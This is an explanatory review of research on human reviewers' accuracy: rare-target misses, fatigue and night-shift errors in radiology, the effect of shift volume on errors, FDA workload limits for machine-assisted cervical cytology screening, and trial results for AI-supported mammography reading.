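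Caruso and colleagues also found that the decision threshold rose by about one standard deviation more in experiments with feedback after every item, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly two. They describe a study in which both experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells became stricter about rare targets only when they received feedback. However, the effect can occur without feedback. Participants in a study by Dewis and colleagues received none and still missed more of the rare targets. Summary feedback after a batch may do less harm than feedback after every item, but all the estimates for it in the meta-analysis come from one publication.

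False feedback can reverse the effect. In one experiment, researchers told searchers that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses, and the searchers then flagged more readily. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people flag too readily. Both methods work by making targets seem more common than they are. An employer who did this to professional reviewers would be deceiving them and would have to handle the extra false alarms.

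Honest feedback works better in a batch that contains many targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect in 2007, and only one helped. They interrupted the rare-target search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. Detection improved, but false alarms increased. The group later gave airport screeners five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many weapons. The screeners spotted more in that set, and the improvement carried over to the last one, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines the related idea of scattering known targets through the ordinary work.

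### Why extra time recovers only some of the misses

The remedies that failed in 2007 included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. However, Caruso and colleagues cite earlier work in which a forced delay made the shift in threshold smaller, but across the studies they combined, time limits did not reliably change the size of the shift.

More time might help less than expected. Suppose the invented reviewer uses the extra time to go back to checking all ten spots. Misses drop from 35% to 18%, but not to the original 8%, because the reviewer still needs more evidence than at first to flag a spot.

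Reviewers may also not use all the time they have. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes an experiment that used eye tracking to control when targets appeared. When targets appeared after about two seconds, people gave up on displays with no target more than three seconds sooner (25%) than they did without the manipulation. They also looked at fewer objects than people whose targets appeared after four seconds. A reviewer who mostly encounters glaring faults may likewise learn to stop early and miss a subtle fault that a longer search would have found.

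### One fault in 10,000

A reviewer who checks 500 items in an eight-hour day without breaks has 58 seconds for each. If one item in every 10,000 has a fault, the reviewer will see a fault about once in 20 working days, or 12 times in a working year of 240 days. If faults arrive at random, more than a third of all 20-day periods will contain none, and the reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing none in any given 60 working days.

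When only about 1 in 10,000 items is faulty, experience teaches the reviewer to expect every item to be sound. That expectation is accurate, and it justifies requiring more evidence before flagging an item. If the consequences of errors stay the same, the usual rule for setting a threshold requires about 100 times as much evidence as when 1% of items are faulty. But the organisation may have hired the reviewer because a miss would be very harmful, and the reviewer can't learn how harmful from the daily run of items.

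Very few experiments have tested faults this rare. The closest evidence comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. Players found illegal items 92% of the time when those items appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time when they appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Even those items could be up to 15 times as common as the faults in this example.

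A reviewer who performs as in the bottom row of the invented table would miss 35% of faults and flag 0.8% of sound items. This reviewer would raise four false alarms a day, catch a fault about every six weeks, and miss one about every 12 weeks. If someone checked every decision and reported the results, the reviewer would hear about roughly 230 false alarms for each miss. Most workplaces would follow up only the flagged items, so the reviewer would hear about the false alarms but almost never about a miss.

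## Does accuracy fall during long sessions and shifts?

The idea that people can keep watch well for only about half an hour comes from the Second World War. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that radar operators hunting submarines detected fewer of them after 30 minutes, and operators looking for aircraft got worse after 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had RAF observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They too got worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30 minutes as the limit for work that needs constant vigilance.

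The rule spread to different jobs, including reading screening mammograms. European guidelines from 2006 indicated that readers get worse after 30 to 40 minutes. At 20 to 30 seconds per reading, that implies batches of no more than 120. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues point out in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (2021) that such recommendations rested mainly on expert opinion.

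Accuracy should be easier to sustain when reading mammograms than when watching Mackworth's clock. An observer who looks away can miss the jump of the clock's hand, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. A reader can also slow down or take a break. Taylor Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but knew of only four that had looked at people doing their real jobs. Two of the four concerned radar. The wartime report described a decline, while a later study of 16 air-defence operators found none.

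### A million mammograms

In England, two experts read each screening mammogram, usually in batches of a few dozen. If readers get worse as a batch goes on, the women at the end get two tired readers. Reversing the order for one reader would prevent this. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of this change with 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This excludes the gain of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, that the researchers had expected from older records.

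The trial is weak evidence about long sessions, though, because the median batch covered only 35 women, or about 40 minutes of reading at an average of 69 seconds each. Only 16 of the 46 centres had systems designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second, which may also have reduced any effect.

Readers often opened one batch straight after another, so the trial's records contain long sessions too. Taylor Phillips and colleagues used the time stamp on each decision to work out how many women's mammograms a reader had examined since last stopping for at least 20 minutes. Their analysis, published in 2024, covers 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. These figures come from their statistical models:

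| Mammograms since the last break | 2nd | 40th | 100th | 200th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.66% | 3.99% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.08 | 6.96 | 6.75 | 6.43 |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 s | 64.0 s | 60.6 s | 55.1 s |

Sensitivity did not change significantly as readers worked through 200 mammograms, which takes two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds each. They became 25% faster and recalled 30% fewer women. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, so fewer recalls spare many women needless worry and tests. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 recalls a year.

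Taylor Phillips and colleagues checked two explanations for this trend that don't involve any change in the readers. The women at the front of the queue might be likelier to have something wrong, or cautious readers might stop early and leave only the quick ones at position 200. Recalls and reading times fell along the session for both readers even when they worked in opposite orders, so the women at the front of one reader's queue were at the back of the other's. They also fell when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length. The researchers left out mammograms read out of turn, since readers sometimes set a hard case aside, but including them made no difference.

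The result for missed cancers is less certain. Cancer detection in the table drops by 9% between the second mammogram and the 200th. The drop is not statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the trend runs from a loss of about 20% to a gain of 3%. The estimate also depends on how a break is defined. Detection rises by 3% over the session if ten minutes without a decision counts as a break, but falls by 4% if only an hour does.

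A small loss in cancer detection would be unsurprising. The first reader catches about 73% of the cancers found at screening or within three years. If such a reader became stricter, so that false recalls fell from 4.0% to 2.6% of healthy women while d′ stayed the same, the standard signal detection model would put the catch rate at about 67%, a relative loss of 9%. This calculation is not in the paper, but its result happens to match the fitted drop. Taylor Phillips and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, that readers start out so willing to recall women that the women they later stop recalling hardly ever have cancer. The data fit both explanations.

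Backmann and colleagues found a clearer loss in Norway, where they analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth mammogram in a batch to 86.9% at the 100th and 82.4% at the 300th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.5% and then 96.8%. Calculating d′ and c for the tenth and 300th mammograms shows that the radiologists became only very slightly worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue (d′ fell from 2.83 to 2.78) but stricter about what they flagged (c rose from 0.21 to 0.46). By the 100th mammogram, they were detecting about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 readings and raising about eight fewer false alarms.

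The size of the loss in the Norwegian data is uncertain for two reasons. Backmann and colleagues counted a miss only when the other radiologist had caught the cancer, so their sensitivity leaves out cancers that both missed. Radiologists also found almost twice as many cancers in the first three mammograms of a batch as after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that coworkers had told the radiologists about suspicious cases, which they then read first. The analysis drops the first three positions, but a few such cases read slightly later would still exaggerate the decline.

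The Norwegian radiologists also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds at the tenth mammogram to 23 seconds at the 150th. Shorter reading times explained only an estimated 17% of the fall in detected cancers. Taylor Phillips and colleagues propose that the multiple-decision model extends to time on task. If it does, the rest of the fall may come from readers requiring more evidence as the session goes on.

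### Fewer polyps by the fifth scan

CT colonography is a bowel scan that radiologists check for polyps and cancers, and one scan can take half an hour to read. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) studied 5,191 of these scans, read by seven radiologists at two hospitals. Later tests confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, compared with 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later. The odds of a confirmed finding fell by 7% with each further scan.

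This looks different from the mammography results. A radiologist who becomes stricter should raise fewer false alarms, so a larger share of the positive reports should be correct. That share stayed at around 90% all day, which left it little room to rise, but the pattern also fits radiologists who search less thoroughly and find fewer polyps. Faster reading can't be the whole reason, because reading times fell at only one of the two hospitals, from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 for the fifth or later. They didn't change at the other, where a normal scan took 34.6 minutes on average.

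Even with steady accuracy, radiologists would find polyps less often in later scans if those scans contained fewer polyps. The reading order was not random, and staff may have marked some urgent scans for early reading, although both hospitals normally worked through them by date. The raw comparison may also reflect differences between radiologists. One radiologist reported 40% of all the scans and found polyps in only 8.4% of them. If that radiologist also read the most scans per day, the raw comparison would exaggerate the decline at later positions. The estimate of 7% per scan comes from a model that allows for differences between radiologists. Applied to the starting rate of 12.3%, it gives about 9.5% by the fifth scan and 8.3% by the seventh. That is still a large loss after what may be only two or three hours of reading these scans.

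### After a day's work and after a night's

The mammography and colonography studies can't separate tiredness from the effects of the queue. Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues came closer to isolating tiredness by testing radiologists before and after an ordinary working day. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe three of these experiments. In the first, 20 radiologists and 20 trainees looked for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays. Their accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it. This score doesn't depend on a reader's threshold for reporting a fracture, so the readers had become worse at telling broken bones from intact ones. The fall corresponds to a drop in d′ from about 1.7 to 1.5.

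The later experiments found less of a drop in accuracy. When 44 readers searched chest CTs for nodules, trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, but qualified radiologists showed no such drop. The third experiment compared 20 radiologists who had just worked eight hours with 20 rested ones. The two groups were equally good at finding major fractures (0.945 and 0.944), but they were made up of different people, and major fractures may be easy to find. Experience seems to protect against an ordinary day's tiredness, at least in tests of an hour or two.

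Outside the laboratory, Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues compared radiology trainees' draft reports with the final versions. The drafts differed more from the final versions as the working day and week went on, according to RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*. Heavier editing can result from clumsier writing as well as missed findings.

Night work reduces accuracy even more. The 12 radiologists in the overnight experiment described earlier lost more than three times as much accuracy as Krupinski's fracture readers. They also took 45% longer per case after the shift, according to AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance*. Readers late in a mammography session work faster and raise fewer false alarms, whereas these radiologists were both slower and less accurate, which points to a loss of capacity.

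Hospital records mostly show that accuracy falls during long shifts. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 scans of the abdomen and pelvis that 32 radiologists read outside normal hours. They made clinically important errors in 2.0% of scans by day and 3.0% by night. The night rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of a shift to 3.7% in the second. Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* reports that the radiologists worked less intensively at night, so heavy workload is an unlikely cause.

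In *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, Ruutiainen and colleagues divided 12-hour night shifts into two-hour blocks. Senior staff found major errors in about 1.9% of the reports that trainees wrote in the last two hours, compared with 0.8% in the first ten. No earlier block had a clear excess of errors, whereas steadily growing tiredness should produce a steady rise. The study also found no effect from the number of reports in a shift. With only 79 errors in 8,062 reports, it could have missed a gradual rise or a moderate effect of volume. It also couldn't separate the effect of long hours from that of the body clock.

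The same group then shortened night shifts from 12 hours to ten. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reports that the rate of major errors on CT scans fell from 2.2% to 1.1%. This is a large improvement, although other things may have changed at the same time. The rate was still higher in the last two hours, at 1.7%, even though the ninth and tenth hours of the 12-hour shifts had been no worse than average. Errors may therefore rise because the shift is about to end, for instance if trainees rush to clear the list before they hand over. Alternatively, the new schedule may have moved those hours to a worse time of night.

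Radiologists' accuracy seems to fall most at night on hard examinations. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, analysed 5.9 million examinations that a US company's radiologists read remotely for hospitals. The rate of major errors rose from 0.15% in the daytime to 0.23% overnight for the types they classed as advanced, and from 0.13% to 0.14% for common types. After statistical adjustment, however, the daytime risk for common examinations was only 57% of the overnight risk, so the size of the night effect for these examinations depends heavily on the adjustment.

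Some studies have not found that accuracy falls on late shifts. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant rise in errors on evening or night shifts. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* also found no significant link between accuracy and shift, even though workload differed greatly between shifts.

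Accuracy appeared to rise during shifts at a Shanghai hospital. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* that senior radiologists corrected 28.9% of junior colleagues' emergency reports early in the day shift and 22.2% later on, compared with 22.9% and 19.0% at night. The junior radiologists had at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift, and after 2 a.m. the load dropped from about 30 reports an hour to 10. But the senior radiologists were also working shifts, so they may have made fewer corrections because they were tired and missed more errors.

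### Do busy shifts have more errors per examination?

In one of the largest studies on shift length, Tarek Hanna and colleagues (2018) searched a year of records from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Among 2,922,377 examinations, they found 4,294 major discrepancies (0.15%) between a first reading and a later review. Errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into the shift. Shifts with a major error contained an average of 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

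The difference in volume could arise even if busy radiologists are no more careless, because a longer list offers more chances to make a mistake. If a radiologist reads 20 examinations in one shift and 100 in another, and every examination carries the same risk of error, the average shift has 60 examinations. But on average five out of six errors will occur in the larger shift, so the average shift size, counted once per error, is about 87.

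The same reasoning applies to the real data. The following calculation is not one that Hanna and colleagues made. If every examination carries the same small risk, the chance that a shift contains an error is proportional to its number of examinations. The average volume of shifts with an error is then

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{\mu} = \frac{67.60^2 + 60.24^2}{67.60} \approx 121$$

where μ is the mean number of examinations per shift and σ is the standard deviation. The observed figure of 119 is almost the same. The volume gap alone therefore does not show that radiologists make more errors per examination on busy shifts. It doesn't show that the risk is constant either, because busy shifts may contain easier examinations.

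Radiologists' shifts with an error lasted 8.97 hours on average, compared with 7.98 hours for those without one, according to Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error*. But longer shifts also leave more time for errors. Even if the risk were the same in every hour, shifts with an error would average about 8.8 hours.

The late peak is more suggestive, since many radiologists had gone home by the tenth hour and fewer were left to make mistakes. But the peak is in the number of errors, and Health Imaging's account of the full paper gives no hourly error rate per examination. The longest shifts may also have been the busiest. The trainees' night shifts are better evidence on this point, because Ruutiainen and colleagues compared errors with the number of reports in each block.

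Ivanovic and colleagues, whose work on reading times came up earlier, measured errors per examination directly. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, took 643 errors on brain and spine scans at one academic hospital and divided them by the number of examinations read in shifts of each size. They then grouped the shifts in several ways. On shifts of 19 or fewer examinations, the rate was 1.34 errors per 1,000. A division into four groups gave these rates:

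| Examinations in the shift | Errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| 11–24 | 1.59 |
| 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The error rate in shifts of 67 to 90 examinations was 2.26 times the rate in shifts of 19 or fewer, which is 126% higher, not 226% higher as Ivanovic and colleagues write. Those two rates come from different groupings of shifts. Within the four-way grouping, the rate at 67 to 90 is 1.9 times the rate in the smallest shifts. Going from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 is a cut of 43%, not the 57% they say could come from limiting shifts to 19 examinations. The lower rate in shifts of 91 or more examinations may be chance, because there were few of them.

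The researchers chose their cutoffs by searching the data for the divisions with the strongest statistical result. This tends to exaggerate differences between groups, so 19 would be a poor general safety limit. They also didn't adjust for how complex the scans were. Busy shifts probably contained more simple scans, so the true effect of volume could be larger than it looks. The quality reviews caught only a fraction of all errors, and all the radiologists were specialists at a single hospital.

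Even if busy shifts do cause errors, the reason may be haste rather than fatigue. In a nine-hour shift without breaks, a radiologist has about 28 minutes for each examination if there are 19 to read, but less than seven if there are 80. A radiologist with 80 to read may hurry from the start and miss as much in the first hour as in the last. To separate haste from fatigue, researchers would need hourly error rates from shifts worked at the same pace. Ivanovic and colleagues didn't analyse shift length, which ranged from six to 12 hours in their study.

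### What may reconcile the results

Control over the pace probably explains much of the difference between the results from Mackworth's clock and the English mammograms. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reexamined six older laboratory experiments to see whether radiologists' performance changed during a session. Sensitivity fell or specificity rose in the longer sets, such as 100 chest X-rays, but not in sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. The largest change came with 100 chest CTs, for which the experimenters had limited the time per case, as AuntMinnieEurope reported. All the sets contained far more disease than is usual in a clinic, so readers may partly have been adjusting to an artificial test.

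A four-month study of 22 airport baggage screeners, cited by Taylor Phillips and colleagues, also supports this. Some screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time, while others could choose when to stop, up to an hour. Both groups detected the same share of the fake weapons that software had added to the images. Detection showed little sign of declining over time when bags came through at a low or medium rate, but it did get worse at a high rate. Self-pacing may therefore offer less protection when the time budget is tight, because reviewers may not feel free to slow down with a long queue waiting.

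The length of each item may matter too. Two hundred mammograms and five colonography scans take roughly the same time to read, but each colonography scan requires a single search of 20 or 30 minutes. A reader whose mind wanders for one minute misses one or two mammograms or a stretch of bowel, and on a long scan may not know which stretch they missed. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* found that accuracy tended to worsen when readers got through more than 50 scans in a batch, and suggests that these scans tire readers sooner than mammograms because each contains more images. With so few types of scan to compare, the idea that item length matters remains a guess.

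Lost sleep has the most consistent link to worse discrimination. The English mammography readers mostly worked sessions of an hour or two and could stop when they liked, so their results don't show how accurate a reviewer would be in the tenth hour of a night shift. The night studies also don't justify making a rested reviewer stop after 30 minutes.

When readers start to require more evidence before flagging an item, those who had flagged almost anything odd miss few additional faults, but those who were already strict may miss many more. The threshold for flagging doesn't always rise. In the English trial, readers recalled 7% more women in the evening and around midnight than at other times of day, without detecting significantly more cancers. A supervisor who tracks only how many items a reviewer flags therefore can't tell whether the reviewer is getting better or worse.

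## What happens to reviewer workload when a machine screens the items first?

The time budgets described so far assume that a person searches every item in full. A machine can change that by screening the items first and picking out what looks suspicious. American laboratories have screened cervical smears this way since 2003. Federal rules limit how many slides one person may screen in a day, so regulators had to decide how many more a person could handle with the machine's help. Their calculation applies to almost any review in which a quick look sometimes leads to a long one.

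### From 100 slides a day to 200

A Pap test looks for cells in the cervix that could become cancerous. Cell screeners search each slide under a microscope and send anything abnormal to a pathologist. In November 1987, a Wall Street Journal headline described "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush, according to Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010). Some laboratories paid by the case, and some workloads reached 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards in 1988, and regulations under it later capped each screener at 100 slides a day. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) says regulators clearly needed a limit but had no robust data to support that number. PathologyOutlines lists lower limits in other countries, with 80 slides a day in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in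 the UK.

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for a screener to look at. The screener can pass the slide if all 22 look normal, but must go through the whole slide if any looks abnormal. The FDA set the limit for this device at 200 slides a day. A second device, FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008 with ten fields per slide and a limit of 170 slides a day.

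Both limits came from the manufacturers' trials. In *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, FDA scientist Faison (2012) explains that the researchers recorded each screener's slides and hours, calculated hourly rates and multiplied them by eight, with no allowance for breaks. They also excluded data from screeners whose accuracy had dropped, which biases the result towards screeners who cope well with speed.

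Few of the screeners had worked close to eight hours a day. Elsheikh (2012), a pathologist who chaired an American Society of Cytopathology task force on the subject, re-examined the trial data. In the ThinPrep trial, six of the eight screeners averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours a day. The fastest screener's rate of 230 slides a day was extrapolated from less than five hours of work. The laboratory with the longest days, 7.8 hours on average, screened 109 slides a day.

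### The FDA's arithmetic

The FDA's calculation starts from the old limit, which leaves 4.8 minutes for each full review. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides needed a full review after the screener had looked at the selected fields. At 200 slides a day that makes 44 full reviews, which take about 211 minutes. The remaining 269 minutes go on the selected fields of all 200 slides, or about 1.35 minutes per slide. A slide that needs both steps therefore takes 6.15 minutes. If X slides need both steps and Y need only the quick look, a full eight-hour day is

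$$6.15X + 1.35Y = 480$$

So 200 slides fit into the day only if about 22% of them need a full review. Many laboratories had been counting every machine-screened slide as one, however long it took. By that count, a screener could be given 100 slides that needed a full review and 100 that needed only the quick look, and stay within the limit. By the FDA's times, that is twelve and a half hours of work. In Faison's milder example, 60 full reviews take 369 minutes, which leaves time for 82 quick looks and makes the ceiling 142 slides.

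The same arithmetic works for any review with a quick first step:

$$\text{mean time per item} = \text{glance time} + \text{share escalated} \times \text{full-review time}$$

Every item takes the glance time, and an item that the reviewer escalates takes the full-review time as well. With the FDA's figures, each additional percentage point of slides escalated adds about three seconds to the average time per slide. Once more than 72% of slides need a full review, the screener would finish sooner by skipping the glance and fully reviewing every slide.

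The FDA's two times are uncertain because the 4.8 minutes for a full review comes from a legal limit rather than from timed reviews, and any error in it carries over into the 1.35 minutes for a quick look. The second device offers a partial check. In its trial, 31% of slides needed a full review, and Faison points out that the same formula gives the device's limit of 170. Calculating both times from the two trials together, without assuming the 4.8, gives 4.7 minutes for a full review and 1.4 for a quick look. These are close to the FDA's figures, but the result is sensitive to small changes in the limit. If the second limit had been 175, the full review would have come out at 3.8 minutes.

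Working laboratories also seem to be slower. One in Ireland took an average of three minutes to view the 22 fields and record the result. If that step took three minutes and the trial's 22% held, eight hours would be enough for 118 slides.

In 2010 the FDA and the agency that inspects laboratories settled on simpler weights. A quick look counts as half a slide, a full review alone as one, and both together as one and a half, and the day's total must not exceed 100. These weights are stricter than the exact ones based on the FDA's times, which would be 0.28 for a quick look and 1.28 for both. The table shows how many slides each method allows.

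| Share needing full review | Mean time per slide | Ceiling by the FDA's times | Ceiling by the 2010 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.35 min | 356 | 200 |
| 10% | 1.83 min | 262 | 167 |
| 22% | 2.41 min | 200 | 139 |
| 42.3% | 3.38 min | 142 | 108 |
| 100% | 6.15 min | 78 | 67 |

Under the 2010 weights, a screener can reach 200 slides only if none needs a full review. If 22% need one, as in the trial, the maximum is 139 slides, which would take about five and a half hours by the FDA's times. If those times are right, the rounding leaves some time for breaks and paperwork.

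### Three screeners speed up

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested what happens when people using the ThinPrep device work faster. Three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory, with 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience, did only screening for eight weeks. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them for about 15% more slides but stressed that this was not a quota. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

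| | Usual pace | Last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses found on rescreening, relative to abnormal slides | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The drop in abnormal findings is less certain than the published P value (below .001) suggests, because the abnormal slide counts for the last phase don't match. The three screeners' individual totals add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%. A drop to that level would have a P value of about .02. The combined results give 300 abnormal slides, which would be 9.7%, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

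Some of the slides the screeners stopped flagging may also have been harmless. The largest fall was in atypical cells, a category for doubtful findings. Among slides in this category, the share that tested positive for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. A higher decision threshold should have this effect, because screeners would stop flagging the least suspicious slides first. Based on the slide totals, HPV-positive slides in this category made up 3.2% of all slides at the usual pace and 3.3% in the last phase, so the fall came almost entirely from HPV-negative slides.

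But the rescreeners did find more misses, 21 in the last phase compared with 11 in the first (P = .08). Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening catches only 30% of misses, so the true numbers may have been about three times as high. The study had only three participants and used different women's slides in each phase. The screeners also knew that a colleague would check everything, which may have made them less careful.

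A second group repeated the design with the FocalPoint device and three other screeners, and Elsheikh reports a larger effect. The screeners' workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, full reviews fell from 38% of slides to 19%, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Six screeners across the two studies is still a very small sample, but the results pointed in the same direction at two laboratories using different machines.

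How well machine-assisted screening compares with manual screening also depends on how rushed the manual screeners were. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) reexamined three large trials. When the comparison was limited to manual screeners who worked under six hours a day, screened no more than 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each, machine-assisted screening was only 81% as sensitive to abnormal slides as manual screening.

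### Why pressure lowers the share of full reviews

The screener decides, one slide at a time, which slides need a full review, although the FDA's formula makes their share look like a property of the slides. By the FDA's times, a full review takes as long as three and a half quick looks, so a screener who is behind can catch up by calling a doubtful cell normal.

The three Indianapolis screeners described doing this when Elsheikh and colleagues interviewed them afterwards. They had ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to search the whole slide, and had treated cells with reactive changes, which irritation or infection can cause, as normal. Their laboratory encourages screeners to look beyond the edges of the selected fields, but they stopped doing so. Two used a timer. Nobody had given them a quota, but they set their own and came to see their main task as getting through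 as many slides as possible. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult cases because it took too long. At times they couldn't remember whether the yeast they had noticed was on the current slide or one from two slides before. All three said they could not keep up the pace routinely.

Skipped full reviews account for only part of the time saved. If a full review takes 4.8 minutes, cutting the share of slides that get one from 25.2% to 20.1% saves about 15 seconds per slide, and the screeners had saved nearly 80. Most of the saving must have come from working faster, probably on the quick look. Saving time there is risky because a fault is caught only if the machine selects a field that contains it, the screener notices it there, and the full review confirms it. If these steps hypothetically succeed 95%, 90% and 90% of the time, the process catches 77% of faults. If the screener notices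 only 75%, the process catches 64%, and more careful full reviews can't recover the faults the screener missed. Elsheikh and colleagues cite a trial in which most of the misses happened because the screener passed abnormal cells that the machine had shown in at least one field.

The 2010 weights also give screeners a small incentive to avoid full reviews. A full review uses as much of the day's allowance as two more quick looks, so a screener near the limit who does one gets through fewer slides. Paxton reports that some in the field have argued this penalises people for finding abnormalities. A laboratory that plans its staffing from last year's share of full reviews can also underestimate the time screeners need. If screeners were hurrying last year, the share will be low, the planned time per slide will be short, and they will have to hurry again.

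### Seventy slides or a hundred

The American Society of Cytopathology objected that even the 2010 limit was far too high. Its task force said the trials had left out breaks, fatigue, and the time spent checking patient histories and entering results. Elsheikh estimated that handling each slide and using the computer take 91 seconds. A screener who reads 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds per slide. That leaves 53 seconds to view 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each, with no time left for a full review.

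In 2011 the society recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the 2010 weights. In an example from Elsheikh (2015), a screener takes a quick look at 100 slides and fully reviews 20 of them. The 80 slides that get only a quick look count as 40 and the 20 that get both steps count as 30, for a total of 70. The society also recommended no more than seven hours of screening a day and a full review of at least 15% of slides, or twice the share of slides with abnormal cells if that is higher. The minimum share is the more unusual idea because it directly counters the temptation to skip full reviews, although a screener could still meet it by fully reviewing the wrong slides.

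Applying the weights to the Indianapolis experiment gives some support for 70. The three screeners averaged 66 weighted slides a day at their usual pace and 83 in the last phase, when they found fewer abnormalities. Both averages are well within the federal limit of 100. The device's label now warns laboratories never to treat the maximum as an expected workload. A pathologist expressed the same worry to Paxton, saying that limits can turn into "something to shoot for".

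New York has been stricter than the federal government, with a limit of 80 Pap slides a day. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health proposed raising this to 100 in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). The proposal would also remove a separate 100-slide cap on mixed work, which the new limit would make redundant, and a rule that lets laboratory directors approve up to 96 slides for screeners with a good record.

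Both versions reduce the limit in proportion to the hours a person spends examining slides. The Indianapolis screeners spent 6.7 hours a day examining slides in the last phase, so the present rule would allow them 67 slides a day and the proposed rule 84. If New York counts slides by the federal weights, the screeners' fastest pace would exceed the present limit but fall just within the proposed one.

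### One radiologist instead of two

In breast screening, AI has cut the number of readings by almost half, with no sign so far that more cancers go undetected. The best evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to the standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

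*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the number of readings fell by 44.2%, while the cancers found at screening rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A 44% cut implies about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two. Since every mammogram got at least one reading, roughly 12% had a second reader.

Finding more cancers at screening would be little comfort if others were slipping through, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the final results:

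| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

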